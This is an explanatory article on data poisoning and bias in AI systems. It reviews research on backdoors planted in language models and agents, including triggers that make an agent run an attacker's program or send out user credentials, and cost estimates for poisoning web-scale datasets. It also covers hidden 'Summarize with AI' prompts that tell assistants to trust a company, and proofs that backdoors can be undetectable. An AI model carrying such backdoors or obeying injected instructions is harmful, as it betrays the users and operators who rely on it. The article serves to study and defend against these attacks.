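# Whether technical fixes can reliably mitigate data poisoning and bias in deployed AI systems

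## What poisoning, bias and a reliable fix mean

Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of data so that an AI system trained on it, or reading it, behaves as an attacker wants. An AI system is biased when it systematically treats groups of people differently in a way that its users or the law consider unjustified. Both problems begin in data, and the many technical remedies include filters that screen training text, scanners that search a finished model for hidden behaviour, and statistical corrections that even out error rates between groups. Many of these work in laboratory tests, but researchers disagree about how well they work in deployed systems, partly because they mean different things by "work".

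### How a model learns, and where bad data gets in

A modern AI model learns the rules it follows from examples rather than having programmers write them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, describes the process. A training algorithm gives the model an example and compares the output with the desired one. If the output is wrong, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text, and the task is to predict what comes next. For a classifier, a system that sorts inputs into categories such as spam and not spam, the example is an item with a label attached. After enough adjustments, the model can handle inputs that were not among its examples. The procedure does not check whether a sentence is true or whether the person who posted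 it meant well.

Bad data can enter at three points. The earliest is pretraining, the first long training on very large amounts of text, which developers gather from across the public web, where anyone can publish. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that some datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes a route that requires no purchase, in which attackers post text in the public discussion areas of ordinary web pages they do not own. Poisoning at this stage is a concern, according to the same paper, because web-scale data is the hardest to vet and undoing the damage may mean training the model again from scratch.

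Fine-tuning, the shorter later training that shapes a model for its use, draws on much smaller datasets. Developers often collect them from crowdworkers or open-source contributors. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these contributions are hard to vet, so an attacker can mix in malicious samples. The attacker can also target a model's behavior more precisely at this stage, because fine-tuning teaches the model which requests to refuse. However, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that an outsider can reach pretraining by putting content on the web, while an attack on a later stage requires access to some part of the developer's pipeline.

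The last entry point is retrieval, in which a system fetches documents when it answers a question and gives them to the model. An attacker who can alter those documents can alter the answers without changing the model's weights. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which poisoning very few entries in a retrieval database had a high success rate and required no training. Assistants that keep a memory between conversations can be poisoned in a similar way. The effect of manipulating an ordinary conversation usually ends with the session, as a security specialist told IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, but a false item in memory may shape an answer weeks later.

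Not everyone counts this last group as poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "poisoning" for attacks on training and call tampering with documents read at run time "indirect prompt injection". The wider sense, which covers both, suits anyone judging a deployed system, since the user gets the same wrong answer either way. The distinction still matters for repair, because an operator can delete a bad document in a minute but cannot delete what a model has learned from one.

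In some systems the stages overlap because the system keeps learning after release. Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, where it learned from its conversations. Within 24 hours users had poisoned it and Microsoft had withdrawn it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Google's Gmail spam filter to let later malicious mail through. Vassilev and colleagues list these among a handful of documented cases, and they consider poisoning difficult in the real world because it requires some control over training. Anyone could gain some control over the training of these two systems by sending messages.

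### Poisoning, backdoors, bias and misinformation

Some forms of poisoning are easier to notice than others. The Gmail campaign aimed to degrade a filter. Attacks that make a model worse overall tend to show up in routine performance figures, so an operator who watches those figures has a fair chance of noticing. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, designed to avoid such detection, that a model shows only when its input meets a condition chosen by the attacker. That condition, such as the presence of a word or phrase, is called the trigger.

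Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, built a simple backdoor. Each poisoned document opened with a passage of normal text, continued with a trigger phrase, and ended in several hundred randomly chosen word fragments. Models trained on a corpus containing these documents learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal prose otherwise, and 250 documents were enough in every size of model tested. Gibberish is harmless and easy to measure, but the same team used fine-tuning data to plant a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

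The standard examples of bias involve no attacker. Scientific American's *When AI Misjudgment Is Not an Accident* mentions algorithms that wrongly mark black defendants as future offenders, and facial-recognition systems that perform poorly on women and darker-skinned people. The facial-recognition systems fail because their developers relied mostly on pictures of white men, which left too few examples of these groups in the training data.

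Misinformation here means false content that a system takes in and repeats as fact. AIhub gives the example of an attacker who wants a model to treat "eating lettuce cures cancer" as fact and therefore publishes many free web pages asserting it. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes a real example, the Pravda network of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, and reports that Atlantic Council researchers found popular chatbots citing its domains. A chatbot can cite a page without endorsing its claims, so these citations show only that the material reached the chatbots.

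Poisoning and bias need different fixes because they have different causes. Poisoning involves an attacker, who can study a deployed filter and write poison that passes it, so a success rate measured last year may not hold today. An attacker who knows the defence and designs the attack around it is called an adaptive attacker. Tests that use only non-adaptive attackers are easy for a defence to pass.

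However, not every attacker is skilled. Microsoft found that companies' "Summarize with AI" buttons hid instructions that tell a visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* reports that the researchers counted more than 50 such prompts over 60 days from 31 companies, which were regular businesses with professional websites and included a security provider. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) describes a protest project, Poison Fountain, whose founders work in AI and ask website owners to link to pages of corrupted data for AI crawlers to collect.

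Bias is easier to fix than poisoning in one respect, because usually nobody is changing the data to defeat the correction. The difficulty is agreeing on what counts as success. A fairness measure is a formula that defines equal treatment of groups for a particular system. One measure might require that innocent people in each group have the same chance of being wrongly flagged, while another might require that a given risk score mean the same thing for every group, and these requirements can conflict. A developer may therefore meet its chosen measure exactly and still run a system that critics reasonably call unfair, and filtering the data cannot resolve that disagreement.

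Bias could also have an opponent behind it. Scientific American's article warns that someone could plant bias on purpose, for instance by knowingly training on a dataset with a familiar skew and later claiming ignorance. The article documents no case of this, but such a denial would be plausible because a deliberate choice of bad data looks the same from the outside as a careless one.

Some misinformation is planted, as with the lettuce pages, but much of it is inherited from sources that were wrong. In *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat confident false output as mainly a reliability problem, with noisy or biased data among its causes. Removing duplicates and choosing better sources help more against honest errors than against propagandists, who can imitate a good source.

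### What sceptics claim, and the reply

Sceptics say that technical fixes cannot be relied on, and they mean at least three things by it.

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) argues that no model can be both accurate and secure if it depends on user-generated data, memorises a great deal and learns from very different users. Results of this type rule out a method guaranteed to work under the stated assumptions, but they do not establish how much a method can reduce harm in ordinary conditions. Some researchers pursue narrower guarantees through certified defences, which are training methods with a proof that up to a stated number of poisoned samples cannot change a given prediction.

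A more practical objection is that existing fixes reduce accuracy too much or are too expensive. Vassilev and colleagues supply a good deal of evidence for this. Differential privacy, a training technique that limits how much any single record can influence a model, offers some protection against poisoning but may lower accuracy. One method of detecting backdoored models requires the defender to first train thousands of other models for comparison. Optimising a system to resist attack may also make it treat groups less equally, so a developer who fixes one problem in isolation can make another worse.

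The remaining version of the claim is that nobody can tell whether a fix has worked. Backdoors are the clearest example. Souly and colleagues point out that typical evaluations can miss them, because a tester who does not know the trigger sees only normal behaviour. A clean result after a repair therefore does not show whether the backdoor is gone. Fixes are also hard to compare. Vassilev and colleagues complain that the field lacks reliable benchmarks, that papers routinely rest on different assumptions, and that new defences often look powerful until someone tries an unforeseen attack. This version of the claim is the most damaging for a buyer or a regulator, who has to decide on the evidence available.

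An opposing view, familiar from other kinds of security, is that several imperfect safeguards can together reduce risk to a tolerable level. Banks, for example, combine locks with alarms, guards and insurance. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that AI developers are adopting this strategy, called defence-in-depth, with safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring afterwards. The update is mainly about misuse by users, so applying the strategy to poisoning is an extension, though a natural one. Defenders can filter or rewrite the data before training (data-level defences), use training methods that limit the influence of suspect samples, and inspect the finished model if they have white-box access, meaning access to its weights and internal activity as well as its outputs. They can also restrict what the model is allowed to do, on the assumption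 that these defences will sometimes fail.

Layered defences can be worth using even if the impossibility results hold. Vassilev and colleagues accept that there are theoretical limits but still recommend adversarial testing, because it can close off many routes and make an attack take more effort than attackers will put in. There is some evidence that effort matters. In a study they cite of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, the attackers who fooled it had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature. This suggests that many real attackers choose easy methods, although the study concerned altered inputs, not altered training data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* says that commercial developers filter and review their data, but that hospitals, banks and government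 agencies may run models with narrower datasets and fewer checks.

The protection that layered safeguards give depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose that each of three safeguards misses one attack in ten. If their failures are independent, one attack in a thousand passes all three. If they all miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through, and the second and third safeguards add no protection. This matters in practice because developers often use one language model to monitor another, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that such monitors may fail in the same cases as the models they monitor. The argument from effort also does not apply to bias, where there is usually nobody to deter.

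### Four questions to ask of any fix

Readers need evidence about a particular system to judge whether the sceptics or their opponents are right about it, and four questions cover most of what they need to know.

1. What was the fix tested against? The usual score for a backdoor defence is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, and it means little without a description of the attack. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers with a fixed trigger pattern. Some of the same defences proved ineffective on malware classifiers when the attacker left the labels correct. With a bias fix one asks which groups the testers compared, and by which fairness measure.

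2. What does it cost in normal performance? Accuracy on clean inputs is part of the answer. Another part is the false positive rate, the share of clean items that a test wrongly flags, which has to be read together with the base rate, or how common the thing searched for is. Take a million clean documents and 100 poisoned ones. A filter that catches all the poison and has a false positive rate of 1% will flag about 10,100 documents, of which 100 deserve it. For a system that makes decisions about people, the false positive rate is the share of those without the predicted outcome whom it wrongly flags, and each of them bears the cost in person.

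3. Does it survive an adaptive attacker, or a changed population? Vassilev and colleagues recount how one research team circumvented 13 published defences against manipulated inputs by designing an attack for each, and they want anyone who proposes a defence to try to break it first. For bias the corresponding strain is a change in the people. A lender may correct its model on applicants from one region and then open branches in another, where incomes, credit histories and default rates differ. The correction was fitted to people who are no longer the ones applying.

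4. Has anyone measured it in live use? The *International AI Safety Report 2026* speaks of an "evaluation gap": results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. Live conditions also move. The success of the hidden "Summarize with AI" prompts varied by platform and shifted over time as providers improved their defences, according to The Decoder, so a single measurement would soon have been out of date. Some outcomes are hard to observe at all. A backdoor leaves no trace in the logs until somebody uses the trigger, and a lender rarely finds out whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid.

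## Estimating how much poisoned data an attacker needs

Poisoning threatens a system when an attacker can deliver enough data to change the model. How much they can deliver depends on how many of the system's data sources outsiders can write to and how much of the planted material survives collection. Researchers have estimated both of these quantities and the amount needed to change a model, mostly with public datasets and with models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

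### How much planted text reaches a training set

Early estimates of the cost were low. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied two ways of tampering with datasets built from public sources. One was to buy expired web domains that a dataset still lists. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) gives a price of about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M this way, or around 40,000 of the roughly 400 million captioned images it lists.

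The other method was to edit Wikipedia just before a snapshot that dataset builders copy. The false text then stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removes it from the site. Souly and colleagues cite the resulting estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads). That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. Carlini and colleagues also proposed inexpensive defences, which are practical here because both methods use sources that a dataset's maintainers know about.

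Comment sections are harder to protect because they are spread over the whole web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* works through the odds for this route in three steps. The team scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies most of the text in open pretraining datasets, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In their own copies of such pages they replaced real comments with planted ones, then processed the copies with the software behind Dolma 3, a newer version of Dolma. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed general rules on matters such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed a check for English, and 47.1% of those passed a quality score, which leaves 5.5%. Multiplying the three steps gives the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the dataset:

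0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

By comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. To get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset, an attacker who chose pages at random would have to try roughly 190,000. One who chose only pages with comments would have to try about 6,300, since about 4% of the comments placed on such pages end up in the dataset.

These figures probably overstate what an attacker could achieve. The team posted nothing on live websites, and an archived page does not show whether the site blocks automated comments or has moderators who delete them. The filtering figures also come from one open pipeline, and commercial developers may filter differently. The method is still useful for comparing routes. The team concluded that online advertising would not work as a route. Advertising networks put outsiders' material on other people's pages, but the adverts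 load separately and their content does not appear in the plain text that crawlers extract.

The estimate is simpler for fine-tuning data. An operator can list the contractors, open datasets and customers that supply examples, and assume that anything they send will enter the fine-tuning data unless someone checks it. Souly and colleagues note that there is less research on whether attackers could infiltrate these sources in practice than on whether they could tamper with web content.

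### The 250-document experiments

Until recently, researchers measured poison as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look safe, because a larger model normally trains on more text, and an attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of it would have to plant an enormous amount. Souly and colleagues tested the assumption that the required percentage stays the same as models grow. They trained 72 models from scratch, in what was then the largest experiment on pretraining poisoning.

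The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest got 260 billion tokens. The team also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions, and ran every combination three times with different random starting points.

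The backdoor was the one that produces gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure it, the team used perplexity, which expresses how improbable a stretch of text is according to a model. For a text of N tokens, where the model gives the i-th token a probability pᵢ, the formula is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Ordinary prose scores low and random word fragments score high. The team gave each model 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text was noticeably degraded at that point.

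The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, and by the end of training perplexity had risen by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The backdoor also appeared at similar stages of training in models of different sizes, after they had processed a similar number of poisoned documents.

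However, the number of documents is an imprecise measure of poisoned data because documents vary in length. The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, about 420,000 in all, while the planted comments in the Common Crawl study averaged 37.5 words. Two hundred and fifty comments would therefore contain far less poisoned text, and neither team tested whether they would be enough. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the 72-model study, points out that an attacker who was sure of getting one web page into a dataset could make the page longer.

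The team then tested a different behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German after the trigger. They resumed training Pythia, a public 6.9-billion-parameter model, from a saved midpoint and varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, whatever their share, but this attack needed more of them. In one version of the test, it took about four batches made up entirely of poisoned samples, or some 4,100 samples, although packing them so densely is inefficient. The number needed is therefore constant for a given attack and training method, and 250 is the figure for one such combination.

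For fine-tuning, the team used Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tried to make it comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples were needed. The team repeated the language-switching test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, where attacks with 50 to 90 poisoned examples succeeded more than 80% of the time at all three dataset sizes. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, mattered more than the amount of clean data. On a dataset of 1,000 examples, changing the learning rate changed the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

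Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors, but slowly and unevenly. Attack success rates in three Pythia models were almost perfect when the poisoning stopped, then fell at different speeds. One model's rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 more steps. Training aimed at the bad behaviour worked better. Fine-tuning poisoned models to answer German questions in English cut the attack success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo and almost to zero in Pythia. But a developer who has not discovered a backdoor would not know which behaviour to correct.

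Anthropic cautions that the main result may not extend to more harmful behaviour or larger models. The backdoors in the pretraining experiments triggered low-stakes behaviour, and earlier work had found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safety training. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models. Anthropic also argues that knowing how much poisoned data an attack needs does not help attackers much, because their main difficulty has always been getting chosen material into a training set.

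### Attacks that need more than 250 documents

Several teams studied harmful behaviour in 2026. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then turned them into agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. All the later training data was clean. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program whenever the trigger appeared.

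With 250 poisoned documents, the agent never ran the attacker's command in any of the five runs. The test favored the attacker, because the researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success if any attempt ran the command. With 2,500 documents, the success rate was between 0% and 1.4%. When poison made up 0.1% of the training text, or about 500,000 documents, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 92.7% of prompts if the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% if it was a rare string of characters. A second way of writing the poison succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts with the same amount of poison and the file-path trigger.

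This does not refute the 250-document result, because the two experiments differ. Running a specific command is more exacting than producing gibberish, and the agents had been through several stages of clean training before the final test, whereas Souly and colleagues measured their gibberish backdoor during pretraining. But nobody should assume that the figure of 250 also holds for dangerous behaviour, and there is no reliable figure to replace it. Fifty thousand documents gave a success rate of 20.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter agent and 0.8% in the larger one, but the difference may be chance, because the researchers did only one run at each of the low doses.

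In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model to estimate how many poisoned examples a backdoor needs. Their attacker publishes the model and controls all of its training, so the study does not address how an attacker would gain access to the training data. The backdoor sent the user's credentials to the attacker once the system date reached a chosen year. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common from about 1,000.

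Near the threshold, the attack's success depended heavily on luck. In four runs with identical data but different random starting points, the attack success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%, while the training loss, the error figure that developers monitor, was almost the same. A developer who trains one model on suspect data and finds nothing could still find a working backdoor after training another on the same data.

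Pallakonda and colleagues agree with the earlier study that the number of poisoned examples matters, rather than their share of the training data. But they varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, which is a much weaker test than the hundredfold range in the Llama experiments.

Evidence on model size is mixed. At the 0.1% dose with the file-path trigger, the agent backdoor's success rate was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest, although all three were trained on the same amount of text and poison. The trend was reversed in the comment study, where researchers planted opinions, such as a preference for Boeing over Airbus, and then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. About 40% of the planted effect remained in the smallest model, which had 65 million parameters, and less than 15% remained in the two largest.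 Since the largest model in either study had 4 billion parameters, extrapolating either result to commercial systems is guesswork.

### Whether clean data dilutes the poison

The constant-number result is surprising because most contaminants become less harmful when diluted. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a partial explanation, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. It calculates how strong, and therefore how visible, a trigger must be when a fraction π of the training data carries it. For a system that only weighs fixed features of its input, the required strength grows in proportion to π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. A network that learns its own features can devote one to detecting the trigger, which changes the exponent to −1/4, and the same attacker then needs a trigger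 only about three times as strong. Tests on small image datasets showed the same gap. The theory helps explain why a little poison can be enough to create a backdoor, but the required strength still depends on the poisoned fraction, so the theory does not predict a strictly constant number of poisoned examples.

Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer everything in German, had written the lists in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, a model trained on both sets answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that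 did not. With twenty times as much poison and no clean data, the rate was at most 4%.

Their explanation is that the clean examples supply a contrast. If every training example contains both the number task and the name Michael, the data doesn't show which one goes with German, and training tends to link German to the task. Once the model has also seen the task without the name or the German influence, only the name predicts that influence. The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poison. Adding unrelated instructions weakened the effect but did not remove it. Pallakonda and colleagues found something similar in their credential-stealing agents. Where poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models almost never showed the backdoored behavior without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 where they did.

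A developer who vets data in batches might fine-tune a trial model on a contractor's file, see nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing the file with in-house examples of the same kind. The trial therefore has to use the full mixture. Clarke and colleagues worked with small models and mostly with hundreds or thousands of poisoned examples. In the German test, a minimum number of poisoned examples was necessary even with plenty of clean data, so there is no sign that clean data makes a very small number of them dangerous.

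Dilution does work against attempts to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a chosen share ε of the training text and measured the relative rise Δ in the model's perplexity on clean text. The results fitted a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

C and a are constants for a given model and length of training. The damage depends on the share of poisoned data, so adding clean text reduces it. The researchers prove that under standard smoothness conditions a would generally equal 2, so halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents they observed were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time, so a developer cannot rely on an exponent measured on another model.

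For attacks that plant false beliefs without a trigger, researchers usually report the poisoned share of the training data. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a training set with medical misinformation. The models became more likely to repeat medical errors, yet scored as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks. In the comment study, planting opinions at the same share raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the favoured company or product from 52.5% to 63.7%. After clean fine-tuning, the gap over an unpoisoned model shrank to 2.3 percentage points. Neither team varied the amount of clean data while holding the number of false statements fixed, so it remains unclear whether planting such beliefs depends on the number of false statements, as backdoors mostly depend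 on the number of poisoned examples, or on their share of the data.

### Attempts on real systems

People have tried to poison deployed systems and have occasionally succeeded. The clearest success was against Microsoft's Tay, because the public could watch the chatbot's behaviour change. Attackers also tried on a large scale to poison Gmail's spam filter. Chatbots have cited the Pravda network, but this does not prove that their training data was poisoned, because a chatbot can find a page by searching the web while answering.

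Nightshade is a free tool for artists that computer scientists at the University of Chicago released in 2024. It makes small changes to an image's pixels so that an image generator trained on the image learns a wrong association, such as producing a cat when asked for a dog. Its creators showed the effect in their own experiments, but outsiders cannot tell how many altered images commercial developers have collected or how many got through their filters.

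The effect of Poison Fountain, a protest project that offers corrupted pages to AI crawlers, is also uncertain. Like planted comments, its pages have to survive extraction and filtering, and the number of participating websites doesn't show how many do. If the project aims to make models worse in general, its influence will also shrink under the power law as developers collect more clean text. A participant who wanted one specific hidden behaviour would need far less material.

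The fine-tuning tests on GPT-3.5-turbo did put backdoors into a commercial model. But the researchers supplied all the data and poisoned only their own versions of the model, so the tests demonstrate a weakness in customised models and provide little evidence about an outsider's chances of success. Publicly known cases are also a poor guide to the true number, because an attacker with a working backdoor has good reason to keep it secret until it is useful.

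## Deciding what can be guaranteed against poisoning

A mathematical guarantee would be better evidence of safety than the small number of known attacks, because it would hold even if attacks had gone unnoticed. Researchers have proved that some guarantees are impossible and designed training methods that provide others, with trade-offs. All of these proofs depend on assumptions about what the attacker controls. Someone who posts web pages controls far less than the company that trains the model, so a result about one may not apply to the other.

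### The argument that accurate large models cannot be secure

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and colleagues, makes the broadest argument against guarantees. It starts with the amount of text that large models need. The English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, and all the world's books have perhaps 10 trillion. In a decade, a billion people who each wrote a page a day would produce a hundred times as much text as those books. Developers who want the most accurate model therefore use text from the public, most of which nobody has checked. Google's language model PaLM took half of its training data from social media conversations and another 27% from web pages. Many social media accounts are fake, and Facebook removed 6 billion of them in 2019.

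The paper then treats training as repeated averaging. At each step, the training algorithm computes a gradient from each person's data, which is a list of numbers showing how each weight should change to fit that data better. The algorithm averages everyone's gradients, moves the weights by that average and repeats the process. In the simplest learning problems, the best model is itself the average of what people submitted. A method that protected all learning from poisoners would therefore have to protect averaging too, so any limit on secure averaging is also a limit on secure learning. Poisoners submit data rather than gradients, but earlier research showed that for some simple models, poisoned data can do as much damage as poisoned gradients.

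Suppose that N people each submit a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space, and that no point lies further than R from the centre. Of these people, f are poisoners. The aim is to find the average of the honest points without knowing which they are. No method can guarantee a squared error below about:

f²R² / (N − f)²

The proof can start from a simple case in which one of 1,000 people is a poisoner, 999 people submit −R and one submits +R. If the person who submitted +R is the poisoner, the honest average is −R. If the poisoner is one of the other 999, the honest average is −R + 2R/999. The submissions are identical in both cases, so any method has to give the same answer to both. The correct answers are 2R/999 apart, so the method is wrong by at least R/999 in one of the cases. With f poisoners among N people, the same reasoning gives an error of at least fR/(N − f),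 and squaring it gives the bound.

The poisoners in this proof can hide without doing anything clever, because honest people differ so much that an extreme submission may be sincere. According to the paper, learning can still be made secure when most contributors are honest and each supplies plenty of data of the same kind. A company that trains a model on readings from its own audited sensors may come close to meeting these conditions, but public text does not meet them, since people will finish a sentence that begins "vaccines are" in very different ways.

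The paper illustrates the scale of the problem with a hypothetical model that has 10¹² parameters and one poisoner in every 1,000 users. If R grows with the square root of the number of parameters, as the paper assumes, then R² is about 10¹² and the squared error cannot be guaranteed to fall below about a million.

### Whether the bound means that behaviour changes

A squared error of a million has to be compared with the size of the data. If R² is 10¹², then R is a million and the error before squaring is about 1,000. The average is off by one part in 1,000, which is the share of poisoners, so the number of parameters has cancelled out. If the error were spread evenly, each of the 10¹² numbers would shift by about 0.001, against a typical size of 1.

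A shift that small may not change anything a user would notice. It could still matter, because poisoners might concentrate it in the few weights that govern one behaviour, and because the averaging happens again at every training step. Even a negligible bound is not reassuring, because a very small share of the training text was enough to create a simple backdoor in the 250-document experiments.

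Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, acknowledges that this kind of argument had not shown whether a large poisoned model is actually worse than a smaller one. Hoang, who also worked on the earlier paper, closes part of the gap for linear and logistic regression, two basic methods that predict by adding up weighted features. He gives them two of the best available protections. One is the clipped mean, which shortens any unusually long gradient before averaging. The other is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. With H honest examples and P poisoned ones, attackers can still make any model they choose a resting point of training once the number of parameters d is large enough:

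d ≥ 169 × H² / P²

The threshold is about 1.7 million parameters at one poisoned example per 100 honest ones, and 169 million at one per 1,000. Size matters because, in a model with very many parameters, the gradient of a single honest example is almost at right angles to the direction the model should move, so each honest example contributes very little. Poisoned examples can all push the same way, so one can outweigh roughly √d honest ones, where d is the number of parameters. The attack is also easy to carry out. For linear regression, the attacker can generate ordinary-looking inputs and label each with the answer the target model would give.

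This result is much stronger than the bound on averaging, but it applies to much simpler models. The proof assumes that honest inputs point evenly in all directions, which is not true of language. It also shows only that training would stay at the attacker's model once it got there. Like the theorem, Hoang's experiments with small images of digits and clothing suggest that extra parameters make a model easier to poison as well as more expressive. A bank could reduce this risk by using a smaller fraud model with fewer inputs, but that is less attractive to a chatbot developer, whose users expect the chatbot to know about everything.

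*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* instead recommends certifying the people who supply data, for instance by giving each person one verifiable digital identity. This reduces f in the formula, but it would not stop real people from posting falsehoods in good faith.

### Backdoors planted by whoever trains the model

These arguments concern outsiders who supply a small share of the data. An organisation that buys or downloads a model also has to worry about whoever trained it. For example, a bank might hire a company to build a model for approving loans, test it on past applications and find it accurate. The company could then privately charge people the model would reject to learn how to alter the last digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning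 Models* and prove that the bank may have no practical way of finding out.

The first method works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge one without the secret key. The attacker adds a component to the model that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's answer. Ordinary applications almost never contain a valid signature, so the altered model behaves like the original. Without the secret key, finding even one input on which the two models differ would take an impractical amount of computing, if certain standard cryptographic tools are secure. Examples of backdoored applications would not help the bank construct another, because each signature fits only its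 own message.

No test that only feeds inputs to the model and examines its answers can expose this backdoor. Someone who reads the weights might find it, because the researchers did not try to hide the component that checks signatures. Their second method also withstands inspection of the weights, but they proved this only for simple networks with one hidden layer. In the main version, the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, hiding a pattern in them. The bank could tell them from truly random ones only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Unlike the first backdoor, this one uses the same small change for every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can copy it.

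A few rounds of further training on clean data will not always disrupt a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer and a proportionate increase in size, so that the usual kind of fine-tuning leaves it unchanged. However, a client would probably become suspicious if fine-tuning had no effect.

Another possible defense is to add random noise to each input and average the model's answers. This works if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs a larger change, and too much noise makes the model useless.

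The client could instead demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure, and supply the random numbers itself. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training, and it is much harder to arrange when the client is paying for expertise as well as computing power, because there may be no agreed procedure to check. For most buyers, the theorem is mainly a reason to care about who trained a model, because a clean test report from an untrusted supplier cannot rule out a backdoor.

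### Backdoors planted through data alone

An outsider who can only supply data has much less power. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that backdoors planted by poisoning would be detectable. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves the related result that poisoning cannot install a trigger rule that only the attacker can work out. The proof covers attacks in which the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned data. For a language model, the label is the response that follows an input.

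The attacker has a rule that decides which inputs count as triggers, and trains the model to give a chosen response to those inputs and ordinary responses to the rest. If the attack works, the model also applies the rule correctly to new inputs, so it has learned the rule from the labelled examples. A defender with the same number of examples, correctly marked as triggers or non-triggers, can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers just as accurately. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, as a cryptographic rule would be, the attacker cannot install it this way. A secret key does not help the attacker, because it can influence the model only through the same labels.

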